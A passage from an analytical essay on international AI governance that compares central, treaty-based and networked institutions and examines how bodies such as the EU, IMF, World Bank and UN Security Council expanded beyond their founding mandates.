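They also thought a central institution might fail to adapt and then break. Lobbyists would have a single target, and a conspicuous failure could discredit better proposals later. But a fragmented system is also open to capture, since only powerful countries and companies can afford to send people to every meeting.

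Another problem is that strict rules put countries off, while rules that everyone accepts may demand very little. Negotiators removed most of the legal obligations from the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later withdrew anyway. Separate agreements on narrower subjects might attract a major power that would never sign a comprehensive treaty, which is probably the best reason to prefer a network for AI.

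Fragmentation also allows forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to the institution most likely to give it what it wants. Rich countries moved the argument over intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite protests from poorer countries. But forum shopping can get around a deadlock. Campaigners for a ban on landmines gave up on slow UN weapons talks and helped bring about a separate treaty in 1997.

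Cihon and colleagues found that secretariats in a fragmented system often cooperate without orders from above, but that this cooperation sometimes gradually produces a centre. For example, the postwar tariff agreement and many smaller trade treaties came together in the WTO over several decades. A network therefore does not permanently protect against central authority, although governments had to negotiate and ratify a new treaty before the WTO could be created.

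They concluded that the design details would matter most, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They recommended watching whether existing institutions contradicted each other, worked together and filled gaps without being told to. By that standard, the record to December 2026 is mixed. The Paris declaration builds on earlier G7, Seoul and UN initiatives and gives the network of AI institutes a role in making evaluations comparable, which is a sign that institutions are organising themselves without central direction. But the largest gap remains, because no institution can settle whether a frontier developer has broken an international commitment.

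Informal groups may also move more slowly than expected. The institutes took about two years to produce their first joint guidance, which covers only methods of measurement. Networks can lose their original focus as well as break up. The summits that began in 2023 with AI safety had turned to "AI Action" by 2025, and Chesterman recalls that many attendees thought the 2025 meeting resembled a trade show.

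Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, returned to the subject in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). According to Chesterman's review essay, Maas doubts that bans on particular AI techniques would work, because most techniques have both harmless and harmful uses. He would rather focus on what AI systems can do. He also thinks that small groups of like-minded experts and countries can establish norms that others adopt later, even if this fragments governance further.

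Chesterman finds this too hopeful. New norms take time, and major changes in world order have usually followed a disaster, as the UN followed the Second World War. The Montreal Protocol was a rare exception. Chesterman mainly objects that Maas writes about what "we" should do, although the people who could do it have different kinds of power and little reason to act together. Governments control markets and chips, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. This is a fair criticism of a case for networks, but it applies at least as much to proposals for a central authority, which would need the same governments and companies to cooperate more closely.

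### A country that refuses inspection

To see where each kind of institution would fail, suppose that governments have agreed to limit training runs to 10²⁷ operations. A country starts a run on 290,000 H100 chips that would reach the limit in about 100 days. The site draws about 400 megawatts, so outsiders know that it exists, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. On day 30 they ask to inspect it, and the government refuses.

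| | Central authority | Treaty agency | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it | The authority's own staff, who license or run every large data centre | The agency's inspectors, from chip records and the refusal itself | AI institutes, chip suppliers, spies or whistleblowers, who may not tell each other |
| Who decides | A council, by majority and without a veto | A board finds a breach by majority, but states decide on sanctions | Each government and company for itself |
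| What follows | Immediate penalties, with force as a last resort | A public finding, then sanctions if the major powers agree | Some countries stop selling chips or ban the model, and others do nothing |

A central authority would probably be the first to know about a prohibited training run, but it would struggle to enforce its rules against a country with nuclear weapons, because it would have to back down or risk a war. A small country without nuclear weapons would lack that protection, even if the authority had misread the evidence.

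The treaty agency would find it harder to act in time. Fifteen months passed between the IAEA Board's finding against Iran in 2005 and the first Security Council sanctions, long enough for four of these training runs. A treaty could save time by setting penalties in advance. But if the penalties depended on the Security Council, a permanent member could veto them, and the accused country might withdraw from the treaty.

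A network might act sooner, because a government that controls an essential supply can cut it off without anyone's permission. Chesterman cites the US restrictions on exports of advanced chips as proof that some states still have a great deal of power over AI. But new restrictions would do little about chips that have already been delivered, and one government's measures can be short-lived. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on exporting the weights of certain advanced models (the numbers that a model learns in training), and the Trump administration declined to enforce them.

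The network's information might be no more reliable than its penalties. An intelligence agency may want to protect its source, and a chip supplier its customer. Without an impartial finding of what happened, the accused government can dismiss the evidence as propaganda, and countries that want to keep trading with it have an excuse to believe the denial.

Which country it was would matter more than the type of institution. A government that imported all its chips and depended on foreign trade might well give in to any of the three. If the United States or China refused, none of the three could reliably stop the run in the remaining 70 days. The best arrangement short of a central authority would probably combine the other two. An agency would establish the facts, and the countries that supply chips and large markets would decide in advance how to respond, much as the main nuclear exporters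 have done.

### Whether networks hide power

A system without a centre can still have very powerful members, and outsiders may find them harder to challenge than an official body. Most of the countries that adopted the Basel capital standard had no seat on the committee that wrote it. China, India and Brazil joined the committee only in 2009. Countries outside it were legally free to ignore the standard, but their banks might then have found it harder to do business abroad. The Basel Committee meets none of the seven points that distinguish a world government, yet its members wrote rules that much of the world adopted.

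Networks can also make it unclear whom to blame. Klein and Patrick note that the lack of an authoritative institution makes it harder to hold governments accountable. If a network's guidance leads a national regulator to approve a dangerous model, the regulator can say it followed international practice, and the network's members can say they only gave advice.

Slaughter answered that members of government networks are public officials who remain responsible to their own parliaments and courts. She also wanted the networks to be more visible, and legislators to form their own. This is a good answer for citizens of a member country with a strong parliament, but it does little for people whose countries have to live with a standard they did not help to write, or whose officials work in secret. According to Chesterman, the Trump administration has arranged for the government to scrutinize frontier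 models before their release, but the scheme is voluntary and its benchmarking process is classified.

Komaitis would rely on independent experts in many countries, so that no single government or company controls the evidence. The Paris signatories' promise to publish their evaluations in a common format could help, but it covers only findings that are not sensitive. AISI describes a post in which Canada's AI institute argues for as much transparency as possible while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards. Withholding those details is sensible, but it means that outsiders will have to trust the evaluators most about the greatest dangers.

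ICANN offers a different model. After the US government gave up its role in the organisation, a new arrangement made the board accountable to what Cameron Kerry and colleagues call "the stakeholders of the internet". Kerry took part in the change, first as a government official and later as a lawyer. He and his colleagues see it as evidence that self-governing groups can last, though they accept that AI raises much broader issues and needs more involvement from policymakers. Almost everyone has a stake in AI, so choosing who should represent the public would be far more contentious than it was for domain names.

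Companies are the hardest members to hold to account. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states still have the decisive say over the agenda, negotiation and implementation of voluntary international commitments on AI, even when companies take part. Chesterman would reply that the companies' own decisions matter more than those commitments do. Both can be right. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to making their digital technology laws comply with human rights, but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect those rights. Google and Meta could stay out of the Paris declaration without breaking any rule.

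Networks are still the safest arrangement for someone who mainly fears a world government, because a country can stop following guidance without withdrawing from a treaty. But leaving is easiest for the countries that need a network least. The United States could ignore the AI institutes' guidance and lose little, whereas Kenya might lose one of its few sources of expertise on frontier models.

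## International bodies that outgrew their founding mandates

A treaty agency, unlike a network, has a central office, a permanent staff and a legal purpose. Thiel's argument depends on such bodies outgrowing their members' control.

International bodies can gain powers in two ways. Members can write a new treaty, which each of them must ratify under its own constitution. Or a body can do more under its existing treaty, because judges read the text broadly, officials develop new practices, or countries that need its money accept conditions they would otherwise refuse. Only the second supports the fear that states will lose powers they never agreed to give up, though critics tend to call both mandate growth. The distinction is a little blurred in practice, since governments sometimes agree among themselves to stretch a treaty without asking their parliaments.

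The European Union, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the UN Security Council all now do things that their founding texts did not clearly provide for. These cases help show how international bodies outgrow their mandates, but they cannot show how often this happens, because this section covers only bodies that did.

### How mandates grow

The main legal mechanism is the doctrine of implied powers. In September 1948 a Zionist armed group killed the UN's mediator, Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem. States had long claimed compensation from each other for such acts, but no article of the UN Charter gave the organisation the same right. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for legal advice, and the Court answered in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949).

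The judges inferred the UN's powers from its tasks. Its members had given it work that it could not do if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together every time, so they must have meant it to have legal standing of its own. The UN also sent people to dangerous places, and it needed to be able to protect them itself because relying on their own governments might weaken their independence. The court concluded that the UN has any power that is "essential to the performance of its duties", even if the Charter does not mention it.

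All fifteen judges agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses, but four voted against letting it claim for the victim's. One of them, the American judge Green Hackworth, argued that implied powers should follow from powers the Charter expressly grants. Inferring powers from a body's purpose can give it far more, because almost anything might seem essential to a purpose as broad as keeping the peace. In this case the consequences were small, and Israel paid the UN about $55,000 in 1950. Israel had not yet joined the UN when the court gave its opinion, but the judges held that the UN could bring claims against non-members too, though they did not suggest that it could make rules for them.

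The American political scientist Ernst Haas described a more political mechanism, which he called spillover, in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). He thought joint control of one industry would create problems in neighbouring ones. For example, a common market in coal works badly if railways charge more to carry foreign coal, so officials who want the market to succeed have a reason to regulate freight rates. Businesses and trade unions then begin to lobby the new central authority, and some come to want it to do more. Haas later lost confidence in the theory, partly because President Charles de Gaulle of France showed in the 1960s that one determined government could hold up the process for years.

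In *Rules for the World* (2004), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore put more weight on expert staff, arguing that international officials gain power by deciding what kind of problem they are dealing with. For example, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) built models that traced a country's foreign payments deficit to its own credit and spending. These models implied that the remedy had to be domestic too, so the Fund became involved in its members' economic policies.

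Tana Johnson found in *Organizational Progeny* (2014) that officials of existing international organisations often help design new ones and try to protect them from close control by governments. A crisis can speed up any of these processes, because governments that would normally argue for years want to be seen to act. Lending can too, since a lender can ask for policies that no treaty requires.

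### From coal and steel to the European Union

The EU grew out of a plan for joint control of coal and steel. When the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed the plan on 9 May 1950, he openly called it a first step towards a European federation. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community on 18 April 1951. From the beginning, its executive, the High Authority, could fine companies directly and raise its own revenue through a levy on their output, but only in those two industries.

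Most of the later expansion came through treaties.

| Step | What changed | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties of Rome, 1957 | A common market for most goods, and a separate atomic energy community | Every member ratified |
| *Van Gend en Loos*, 1963 | People and firms could enforce parts of the treaty in national courts | The European Court of Justice |
| *Costa v ENEL*, 1964 | Community law prevailed over conflicting national law | The European Court of Justice |
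| Environmental and regional measures, 1970s | The Community acted in fields the treaty had not assigned to it | All the governments, under a gap-filling clause |
| Single European Act, 1986 | Far more majority voting, and express powers over the environment | Every member ratified |
| Maastricht Treaty, 1992 | The European Union, and a plan for a single currency | Every member ratified |
| Lisbon Treaty, 2007 | More majority voting, and an express right to leave | Every member ratified |

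Ratification was an obstacle. The French National Assembly blocked a plan for a European army in 1954. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and accepted it a year later, after Denmark won exemptions from the single currency and joint defence. French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005, but much of its content reappeared in the Lisbon Treaty, which the French and Dutch parliaments approved without another referendum. Their consent was lawful, but some voters understandably felt ignored.

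The two court cases are better evidence for people who fear growth without consent. Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport firm, imported a chemical from West Germany. The Netherlands had moved the chemical into a different tariff category, raising the duty from 3% to 8%, although the treaty forbade members to increase duties on each other's goods. The firm wanted a Dutch court to apply the treaty directly. The Dutch, Belgian and West German governments all argued against this. Under ordinary international law, the usual remedy would have been for another government or the European Commission to sue the Netherlands.

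On 5 February 1963 the European Court of Justice (1963) ruled for the firm, Van Gend & Loos. It held that the treaty had created "a new legal order of international law", for which states had limited their sovereign rights "albeit within limited fields", and that the treaty gave rights to individuals as well as duties to governments. The judges reasoned that letting national courts send them questions about Community law, as the treaty did, would make little sense if people could not rely on that law in national courts. Mańko (2023), in *60 years of Van Gend & Loos*, counts the judgment among the foundations of EU constitutional law.

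*Costa v ENEL* followed on 15 July 1964. Flaminio Costa, a lawyer in Milan, had refused to pay a small electricity bill in protest at Italy's nationalisation of the industry. The Italian government argued that its courts had to apply the nationalisation law because it was newer than the treaty. No clause in the treaty gave Community law priority over national law, but the European court ruled that it had priority. It reasoned that if each country could override common rules with a later law, the rules would soon differ from one country to the next. Maastricht University's *Van Gend en Loos case* explains that this judgment and *Van Gend en Loos* together made Community law part of the law that national judges enforce, even when their own governments try to depart from it.

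The governments could have reversed either ruling by amending the treaty, but an amendment needed the agreement of all six, so any government that liked a ruling could protect it. Unanimity makes it hard for a body to gain powers by treaty, but it also makes powers gained through the courts hard to undo. Still, in 1992 the members attached a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that limited the cost of a court ruling on equal pensions. They made no such attempt with the 1964 judgment, and in 2007 they endorsed it in a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty. National judges could also have refused to cooperate, and Germany's constitutional court has set conditions on its own cooperation.

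Article 235 of the 1957 treaty let governments expand the European Economic Community's work without seeking approval from every national parliament. Ministers could take "appropriate measures" by unanimous vote when action was necessary to achieve one of the Community's aims and the treaty had not provided the powers. The leaders agreed to make full use of the article at a summit in Paris in October 1972. Governments used it to create a regional development fund in 1975 and to protect wild birds in 1979, although it had been written for a common market. The Community gained express environmental powers only in 1987, when the Single European Act took effect. No government could be outvoted on these measures, but national parliaments had more reason to complain because the Community's work could expand without their approval.

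The founders, the Commission, many businesses and, most of the time, the member governments wanted the Community to grow. Member states ratified the largest transfers of power, including the currency and most majority voting. The judges mainly changed how strongly the rules bound people, rather than which subjects the rules covered. The EU's record is therefore better evidence that governments give power to international bodies than that those bodies seize it. Still, *Van Gend en Loos* shows that a court can find much more in a treaty than half of the governments that signed it thought it contained.

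### How lending reached domestic policy

The IMF and the World Bank started with narrower jobs than they have now. The 1944 Bretton Woods conference assigned the IMF to support stable exchange rates and lend to countries that could not pay for their imports. The World Bank was to finance postwar reconstruction and development. The IMF lost much of its original work when the major currencies began to float in 1973, but it kept its power to attach conditions to loans.

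For about four decades, the conditions on IMF loans were fairly predictable. The IMF might tell a borrower to cut its budget deficit, tighten credit or devalue its currency, but it let the government choose which taxes to raise or what spending to cut. This changed in the 1980s. For *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014* (2016), Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King read 4,590 loan documents and extracted 55,465 conditions applied to 131 countries. They distinguish quantitative conditions, which set a target such as a limit on borrowing, from structural conditions, which specify the means, such as privatising a company or rewriting a tax law.

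| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Structural conditions, average per programme in a year | Very few in the mid-1980s, about 16 in 1998–99 and 12.1 in 2014 |
| All conditions, median per programme in a year | About 42 in 1996–2007, 33 to 35 just after the 2008 financial crisis and 44 in 2014 |
| Programmes with conditions on state-owned companies | 70–80% in the mid- and late 1990s, and 50–60% in more recent years |
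| Programmes with conditions on laws, business regulation or similar institutions | 63% in 2014 |

The number of conditions varied widely between countries. China had 28 in its single one-year programme in 1986–87. Mauritania spent 25 of the 30 years under IMF programmes and had 1,058 conditions, or about 42 for each of those years. Russia in 1998 and Ukraine in 1999 had more than 140 each.

Counting conditions has limits, because selling the national telephone company and adjusting a borrowing ceiling each count as one. The rules for counting also affect the totals. *Conditionally yours*, a 2014 report by Eurodad, a network that campaigns on debt, found an average of only 19.5 conditions per programme, though the number had recently risen. The Fund became less demanding in some areas. Kentikelenis and colleagues could not find any condition from the previous decade that told a country to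 open its borders to capital flows, a policy the Fund had once favoured.

The first expansion of the International Monetary Fund's loan conditions has been attributed to pressure from the United States, which wanted programmes to include market reforms. Each department of the Fund also had reason to add conditions, because it could press for the reforms it cared about and leave the borrower to carry out the whole list. Some borrowing governments probably welcomed conditions that let them blame the Fund for unpopular reforms.

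The Fund's Executive Board approves every loan, so it could have stopped the growth. But votes on the board depend mainly on a country's financial stake, and the rich countries with the most votes had stopped borrowing. Borrowers could refuse the terms, but that is hard for a government that cannot pay for fuel or medicine. Countries that could manage without the Fund often did, and by the mid-2000s it had so few borrowers that it was laying off staff. After the 2008 crisis struck, G20 leaders committed $750 billion in 2009 to expand its lending. The Fund had promised to reduce its loan conditions after heavy criticism in the late 1990s, but the 2014 figures suggest that the promises had only a partial effect.

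The World Bank expanded into a wider range of subjects. Its charter requires it to consider only economic factors and to stay out of politics. In 1990 its chief lawyer advised that it could still address some questions of government if they affected the economy, and in 1996 its president, James Wolfensohn, called corruption a "cancer" that held back development. The Bank had come to treat a political subject as an economic one, much as Barnett and Finnemore's theory would predict. A 1999 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment blamed the Bank's growing number of goals partly on its owners and managers, who disagreed about its purpose.

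Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the World Bank, gave the complaint its usual name in her 2001 Foreign Affairs article, *The World Bank's Mission Creep*. An article reposted by Global Policy Forum quotes her as saying that the Bank has so many tasks that calling it manageable "strains credulity". According to IDEAs, a network of development economists, she called in 2006 for the Bank's main lending arm to be closed. Her criticism differs from Thiel's because she thought the Bank had taken on more than it could do well. That is a reason to expect failure and waste from a body that grows too much, but hardly tyranny.

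### How the Security Council began to legislate

Members of the United Nations promise in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. For most of its history, the Council used this power to deal with particular conflicts. In the 1990s it also began setting up war crimes tribunals and administering territories, but *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik 2005) argues that even these activities were tied to specific places where the Council was trying to restore peace.

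After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council went much further. On 28 September, in a three-minute meeting, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373. The resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), required all states to make the financing of terrorism a serious crime, freeze terrorists' assets without delay and deny them safe haven. It named no country, set no end date and did not define terrorism. Many of its financial rules came from a 1999 treaty that only four countries had ratified, and the Council made those rules binding on all states.

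In the resolution, the Security Council also created a committee to monitor compliance and told it to "delineate its tasks", that is, to define its own work. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon, 2005) records a statement by Costa Rica's representative that the Council had legislated for the rest of the international community for the first time in history. Few governments objected at the time.

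Governments objected much more to the Security Council's next attempt to legislate. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked for a resolution to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The five permanent members negotiated a draft first, and other governments then discussed it in an open debate on 22 April 2004. According to the United Nations' *Speakers in Security Council Debate on Weapons of Mass Destruction Express Doubts* (2004), India worried that the Council was taking on ever wider powers to legislate, and South Africa called any far-reaching authority of that kind unjust and unsustainable. Spain, which supported the draft, said that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community" and should therefore seek consensus.

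The Council adopted resolution 1540 six days later, by 15 votes to none. It requires all states to pass and enforce laws that stop private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. In response to objections, the sponsors revised the draft three times, and China got a reference to intercepting shipments removed. The final text let each country write its own laws and did not require any country to join a treaty. Pakistan voted in favour, but its ambassador told the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" and that Pakistan would accept no inspections of its nuclear sites.

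One of the concessions was a time limit. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* set up a committee to review countries' progress for "no longer than two years". The Council has repeatedly renewed the committee instead of letting it expire, most recently for ten years, and its mandate now runs until 30 November 2032, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2663*.

The United States was the main force behind both resolutions. Any permanent member could have vetoed them, and any seven of the Council's fifteen members could have blocked them by not voting in favor. The other 176 members of the UN in 2004 had no vote and no dependable way to challenge the result in court. In 1995 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the law limited the Council's powers, but in 1997 a trial chamber of the tribunal for Rwanda held that judges could not review the Council's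 assessment of what threatens the peace.

Scholars disagree about whether this made the Council a legislature. *Interpretation of legislative Security Council resolutions* (Duijzentkunst, 2008) says the two resolutions were legislative because they set general rules with no geographic or time limit. *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) rejects the idea that the Council has become the lawmaking arm of a world government. It says the Council has largely avoided such resolutions in the past decade and that political changes have made any further expansion impossible.

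The UN Security Council still seems able to impose general rules on states. It did so on foreign terrorist fighters in 2014 and on airline passenger data in 2017, and that legal precedent remains available whenever the five permanent members agree. Their relations have become much worse since then, however, and in April 2024 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on nuclear weapons in space.

### What changed on the seven-point test

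The three cases look less alike when each change appears separately.

| Point | European Union | IMF and World Bank | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compulsory membership | No change: countries apply to join | No change | No change: it already bound every UN member |
| 2. Open-ended field | Large increase, mostly by treaty | Large increase for borrowers, by practice | Some increase, from particular conflicts to general dangers |
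| 3. Decides its own limits | Some increase: its judges settled how far its law prevails, but members still write the treaties | Little change: their boards have always interpreted their charters | Some increase: it applied its own idea of a threat far more widely |
| 4. Binds dissenters by majority | Large increase, by treaty | Little change: votes have always depended on financial stakes | Large increase in practice: an old voting rule now produced general laws |
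| 5. Acts on persons and firms | Large increase, through the court | No change: it works through governments | Little change: states had to pass and enforce the laws |
| 6. Own force and revenue | Some increase in revenue, but no army | No change in force; loans provide income | No change |
| 7. No lawful exit | Moved the other way: Lisbon added a right to leave, which Britain used | No change | No change |

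The EU gained the most formal power, mainly with its members' consent. The IMF gained little formal power, but a borrower in trouble might find it harder to refuse the IMF than an EU member would to resist Brussels. The test measures only part of that pressure. The Security Council comes closest to what Thiel fears, because fifteen governments made permanent rules for the whole world without asking the others. But it relied on each state to carry out those rules, and no world police force appeared.

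### Where an AI body would be most exposed

Expert staff would probably do more than anything else to expand an AI agency's mandate. Suppose a treaty allowed the agency to restrict models with "dangerous capabilities". Its staff would have to decide which tests to use, what score was too high, and whether skill at political persuasion was dangerous in the same way as skill at designing a virus. Each choice would look technical, but together they would determine what the agency controlled. Nuclear inspectors have less room to expand their mandate this way because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not depend on judgments about what is harmful.

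Governments would also struggle to check the experts' work, because few can test a frontier model themselves. Finance ministries, by comparison, employ economists who can argue with the IMF. Dependence on experts could also shrink a mandate if most of the people who understood the models worked for the companies that built them, since they might persuade the agency to do too little.

Technical change would add to the pressure through what Haas called spillover. As training became more efficient, the staff of an agency that limited only the largest runs could reasonably say that, to do their job, they also needed to look at smaller data centres, algorithms and perhaps the research itself.

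The agency's powers would then depend heavily on how its mandate was written. If its mandate were to "keep AI under human control", the reasoning in the 1949 opinion could justify almost any inspection power as essential to its duties. A closed list of powers would leave much less room for expansion. When the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted more intrusive inspections in the 1990s, it asked each state to accept a new protocol. Designers who wanted a quicker method could copy Europe's gap-filling clause, though that clause required every government to agree.

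A serious AI disaster would probably bring in the Security Council, which could follow the example of resolution 1540 and require every state to keep certain AI models or chips away from private groups. That resolution exempts anyone acting under a state's lawful authority, so a licensed American or Chinese company might be largely unaffected while a university in a smaller country faced new controls. The US government's hostility to global AI governance would not necessarily prevent this, because a government that can veto resolutions and write the first draft has much less to fear from a global rule than one that can do neither. In December 2025, three months after Kratsios, speaking at the Council, rejected centralised control of AI, the United States drafted the resolution that extended the mandate of the Council's counter-terrorism experts, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism*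 (2025). The Council adopted it unanimously, and the mandate now runs until 5 January 2029.

Financial pressure would matter less unless the agency controlled something countries badly needed. Several proposals would give members access to computing power or advanced models. This would make joining more attractive, but the conditions on access could multiply, as they did for IMF loans. A country with no chips of its own would find those conditions hard to refuse. The United States and China would be least exposed to that pressure, although they build most of the systems the agency would exist to control.

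## How common mandate growth is and what has stopped it

A fair estimate of how often international bodies outgrow their mandates has to include those that stayed the same, stopped working or closed, as well as famous cases such as the EU and the IMF. Several datasets now do this, and they suggest that formal authority usually grows a little and rarely shrinks, but that many international bodies achieve little or disappear.

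### Formal authority since 1950

*From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) covers 76 organisations from 1950, or from their founding, to 2010. It gives each one a yearly score between 0 and 1 for delegation and another for pooling. Each score is an average across six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, changing the founding treaty, setting the budget, dealing with members that break financial rules, and making policy.

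The delegation score depends on how much say people who take no instructions from governments have in setting the agenda, making final decisions and settling disputes. The pooling score starts with the voting rule: 0.33 for consensus, 0.66 for a qualified majority and 1 for a simple majority. It then falls if decisions are not fully binding or need ratification. For example, a final decision by simple majority scores 0.5 if it binds only the states that later ratify it, which is less than the score for a directly binding decision by qualified majority.

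| | Delegation | Pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Average in 1975 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Average in 1992 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Average in 2010 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Organisations that gained | 44 | 37 |
| Organisations that did not change | 27 | 27 |
| Organisations that lost | 5 | 12 |

The averages cover the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975–2010, and the counts cover all 76 over their recorded history. The rise in delegation is roughly equivalent to replacing temporary arbitration between states with a permanent tribunal that can hear private complaints and authorise retaliation. This substantial change still left the average organisation only a quarter of the way up the scale. Apart from the EU, a partial exception, none of the 76 has come close to being a government.

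The data are fairly reassuring about Thiel's fear of growth that members cannot stop. Hooghe and colleagues found almost no association between an organisation's typical level of delegation and how much that level changed, and concluded that delegation "does not appear to feed on itself". But delegation rarely fell. *Discovering cooperation* (Lenz, Ceka and colleagues, 2022) extended the delegation scores to 2019 for 41 regional organisations and found only 22 declines in 1,888 year-to-year comparisons. Growth slowed in the 2010s, and domestic politics may be one reason. In organisations made up mostly of democracies, taking on more policies usually led to more delegation, but this effect disappeared when the press reported around 30 protests a year against the organisation.

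The organisations whose members pool the most authority tend to be global bodies with a specific task, such as the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Most had majority voting from the start. Anyone worried about being outvoted in an AI agency therefore has more reason to examine its founding treaty than its later growth, which may add little to that risk.

Both studies score written rules, so they miss most informal power and most changes in practice, such as the IMF's extra loan conditions and the Security Council's move into legislation. The scores can also make an organisation look strong even if governments ignore its decisions. And since extra delegation usually requires treaty reform, member states chose much of the recorded increase.

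### Dormant and dead organisations

Many organisations are too weak to outgrow their mandates. *Life, Death, or Zombie* (Gray, 2018) examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed at free trade among their members. It classed about 52% as alive, nearly 38% as "zombies" and about 10% as dead. Zombies were still active, but their members traded less than a standard economic model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language.

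This method can mistake growth for failure. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade, but in 1990 it moved into security and intervened in Liberia's civil war. Judged on trade alone, it looks like a zombie, although it has taken on a job much more sensitive than trade. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026) treats "change" as a separate category and notes that an organisation can preserve its legal authority until political conditions improve merely by continuing to meet. Critics of global governance could reasonably see that as a danger, because powers unused for decades may still be available.

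Many intergovernmental organisations have also ended outright. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, cite a dataset in which 200 of the 534 created since 1815 have ended. The exact share depends on the definition. On a slightly longer list, 218 of the 561 founded between 1815 and 2005 had ceased to exist by 2015, at an average age of 23. But 61 of those had a successor and another 40 merged with or joined another body, so some of the work probably continued elsewhere in almost half the cases.

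An AI agency would probably be harder to abolish than most international organisations. Global organisations have lasted much longer than regional ones, and technical organisations longer than security ones, though an AI agency might be both technical and a security organisation. Counts of abolished organisations leave out bodies that other international organisations created, so they cannot show whether officials extend their reach by founding new bodies.

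### The health agency that asked about nuclear weapons

In May 1993 the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) voted to ask the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The assembly reasoned that no health service could cope with even one nuclear explosion, so prevention was the only way to deal with the effects, and that prevention required knowing whether the weapons were legal. The WHO thus moved from health into arms control through steps that each sound sensible.

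The International Court of Justice declined to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) whether a state's use of nuclear weapons would be lawful. *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) accepts that the WHO may deal with the medical consequences of a nuclear attack. But those consequences would be the same whether or not the attack was lawful, so the WHO did not need an answer. The last of the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution is "generally to take all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization", but even this did not cover the question.

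The court based its decision on the "principle of speciality". States have a general right to act, but an international organisation has only the powers that its members gave it for a particular purpose, and any others that those powers necessarily imply. The court quoted the test for implied powers that it had used in 1949 to let the UN claim compensation, but this time used it to limit an organisation's powers. It also rejected the argument that the assembly's vote had settled the question, because a majority can follow every voting rule and still exceed the organisation's powers. The court voted 11 to 3, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*.

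The International Court of Justice's refusal to answer the WHO had little practical effect, because on the same day the court answered a similar question from the UN General Assembly, whose field includes disarmament. The Assembly had asked its question in December 1994 (International Court of Justice's *Legality of the threat of use of nuclear weapons*, 1996).

The case is less reassuring about what would happen with an AI agency. The judges could consider the WHO's powers only because the WHO had asked them for advice. No government could have sued the WHO in that court for exceeding its powers, because only states can be parties to lawsuits there. The judges also treated an organisation's practice as evidence of what its treaty means. They found no record of the WHO ruling on the legality of weapons, but an agency that had done something for years without objection would have had a better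 argument that its treaty allowed it.

### Germany's constitutional court

National courts can review an international body on their own authority. In June 2009 the German Constitutional Court (2009) upheld the EU's Lisbon Treaty but ruled that an accompanying German law gave the country's parliament too little say in European affairs. It also said it would check whether EU institutions had evidently exceeded the powers conferred on them or violated Germany's constitutional identity. A year later it limited its review of exceeded powers to obvious breaches that significantly shift power away from the member states.

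On 5 May 2020, Germany's constitutional court ruled for the first time that an EU institution had exceeded its powers. The European Central Bank (ECB) had bought more than €2 trillion of bonds, mostly government debt, to raise inflation, which it considered too low. Critics in Germany argued that purchases on this scale were economic policy, which the treaties leave largely to governments. The EU's Court of Justice had approved the programme in 2018. The German judges held, by seven votes to one, that the ECB had not shown it had weighed the programme's wider effects on savers, house prices and public debt. They also held that the European court had exceeded its own powers by approving the programme without checking this properly. They ordered Germany's central bank to stop taking part within three months unless the ECB justified the programme better.

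The ECB provided documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied in July, and the purchases continued. The ruling therefore made an international body explain its work but did not stop it. Whether that was a good result depends on how seriously one takes the original complaint.

It also set an awkward example for other national courts. In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution, while the Polish government was resisting European rulings on the independence of its judges. If every member's courts can decide what an organisation may do, the rules may end up differing between countries. This would damage an AI agency most in the United States and China, the countries that matter most. An American court could block inspections even if the president supported them, while a Chinese court would be very unlikely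 to rule against its own government's interpretation.

### Empty seats, unpaid dues and missing armies

Governments that lose in court, or have no court to go to, can use cruder methods. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body used to hear appeals in trade disputes. It had seven members who served four-year terms, and three of them sat on each case. Under WTO rules, the body's rulings could not "add to or diminish" the rights and obligations in the organization's agreements. American officials complained for years that the rulings did so. They objected, for example, when the body rejected the US practice of ignoring higher-priced sales when calculating duties on unfairly cheap imports.

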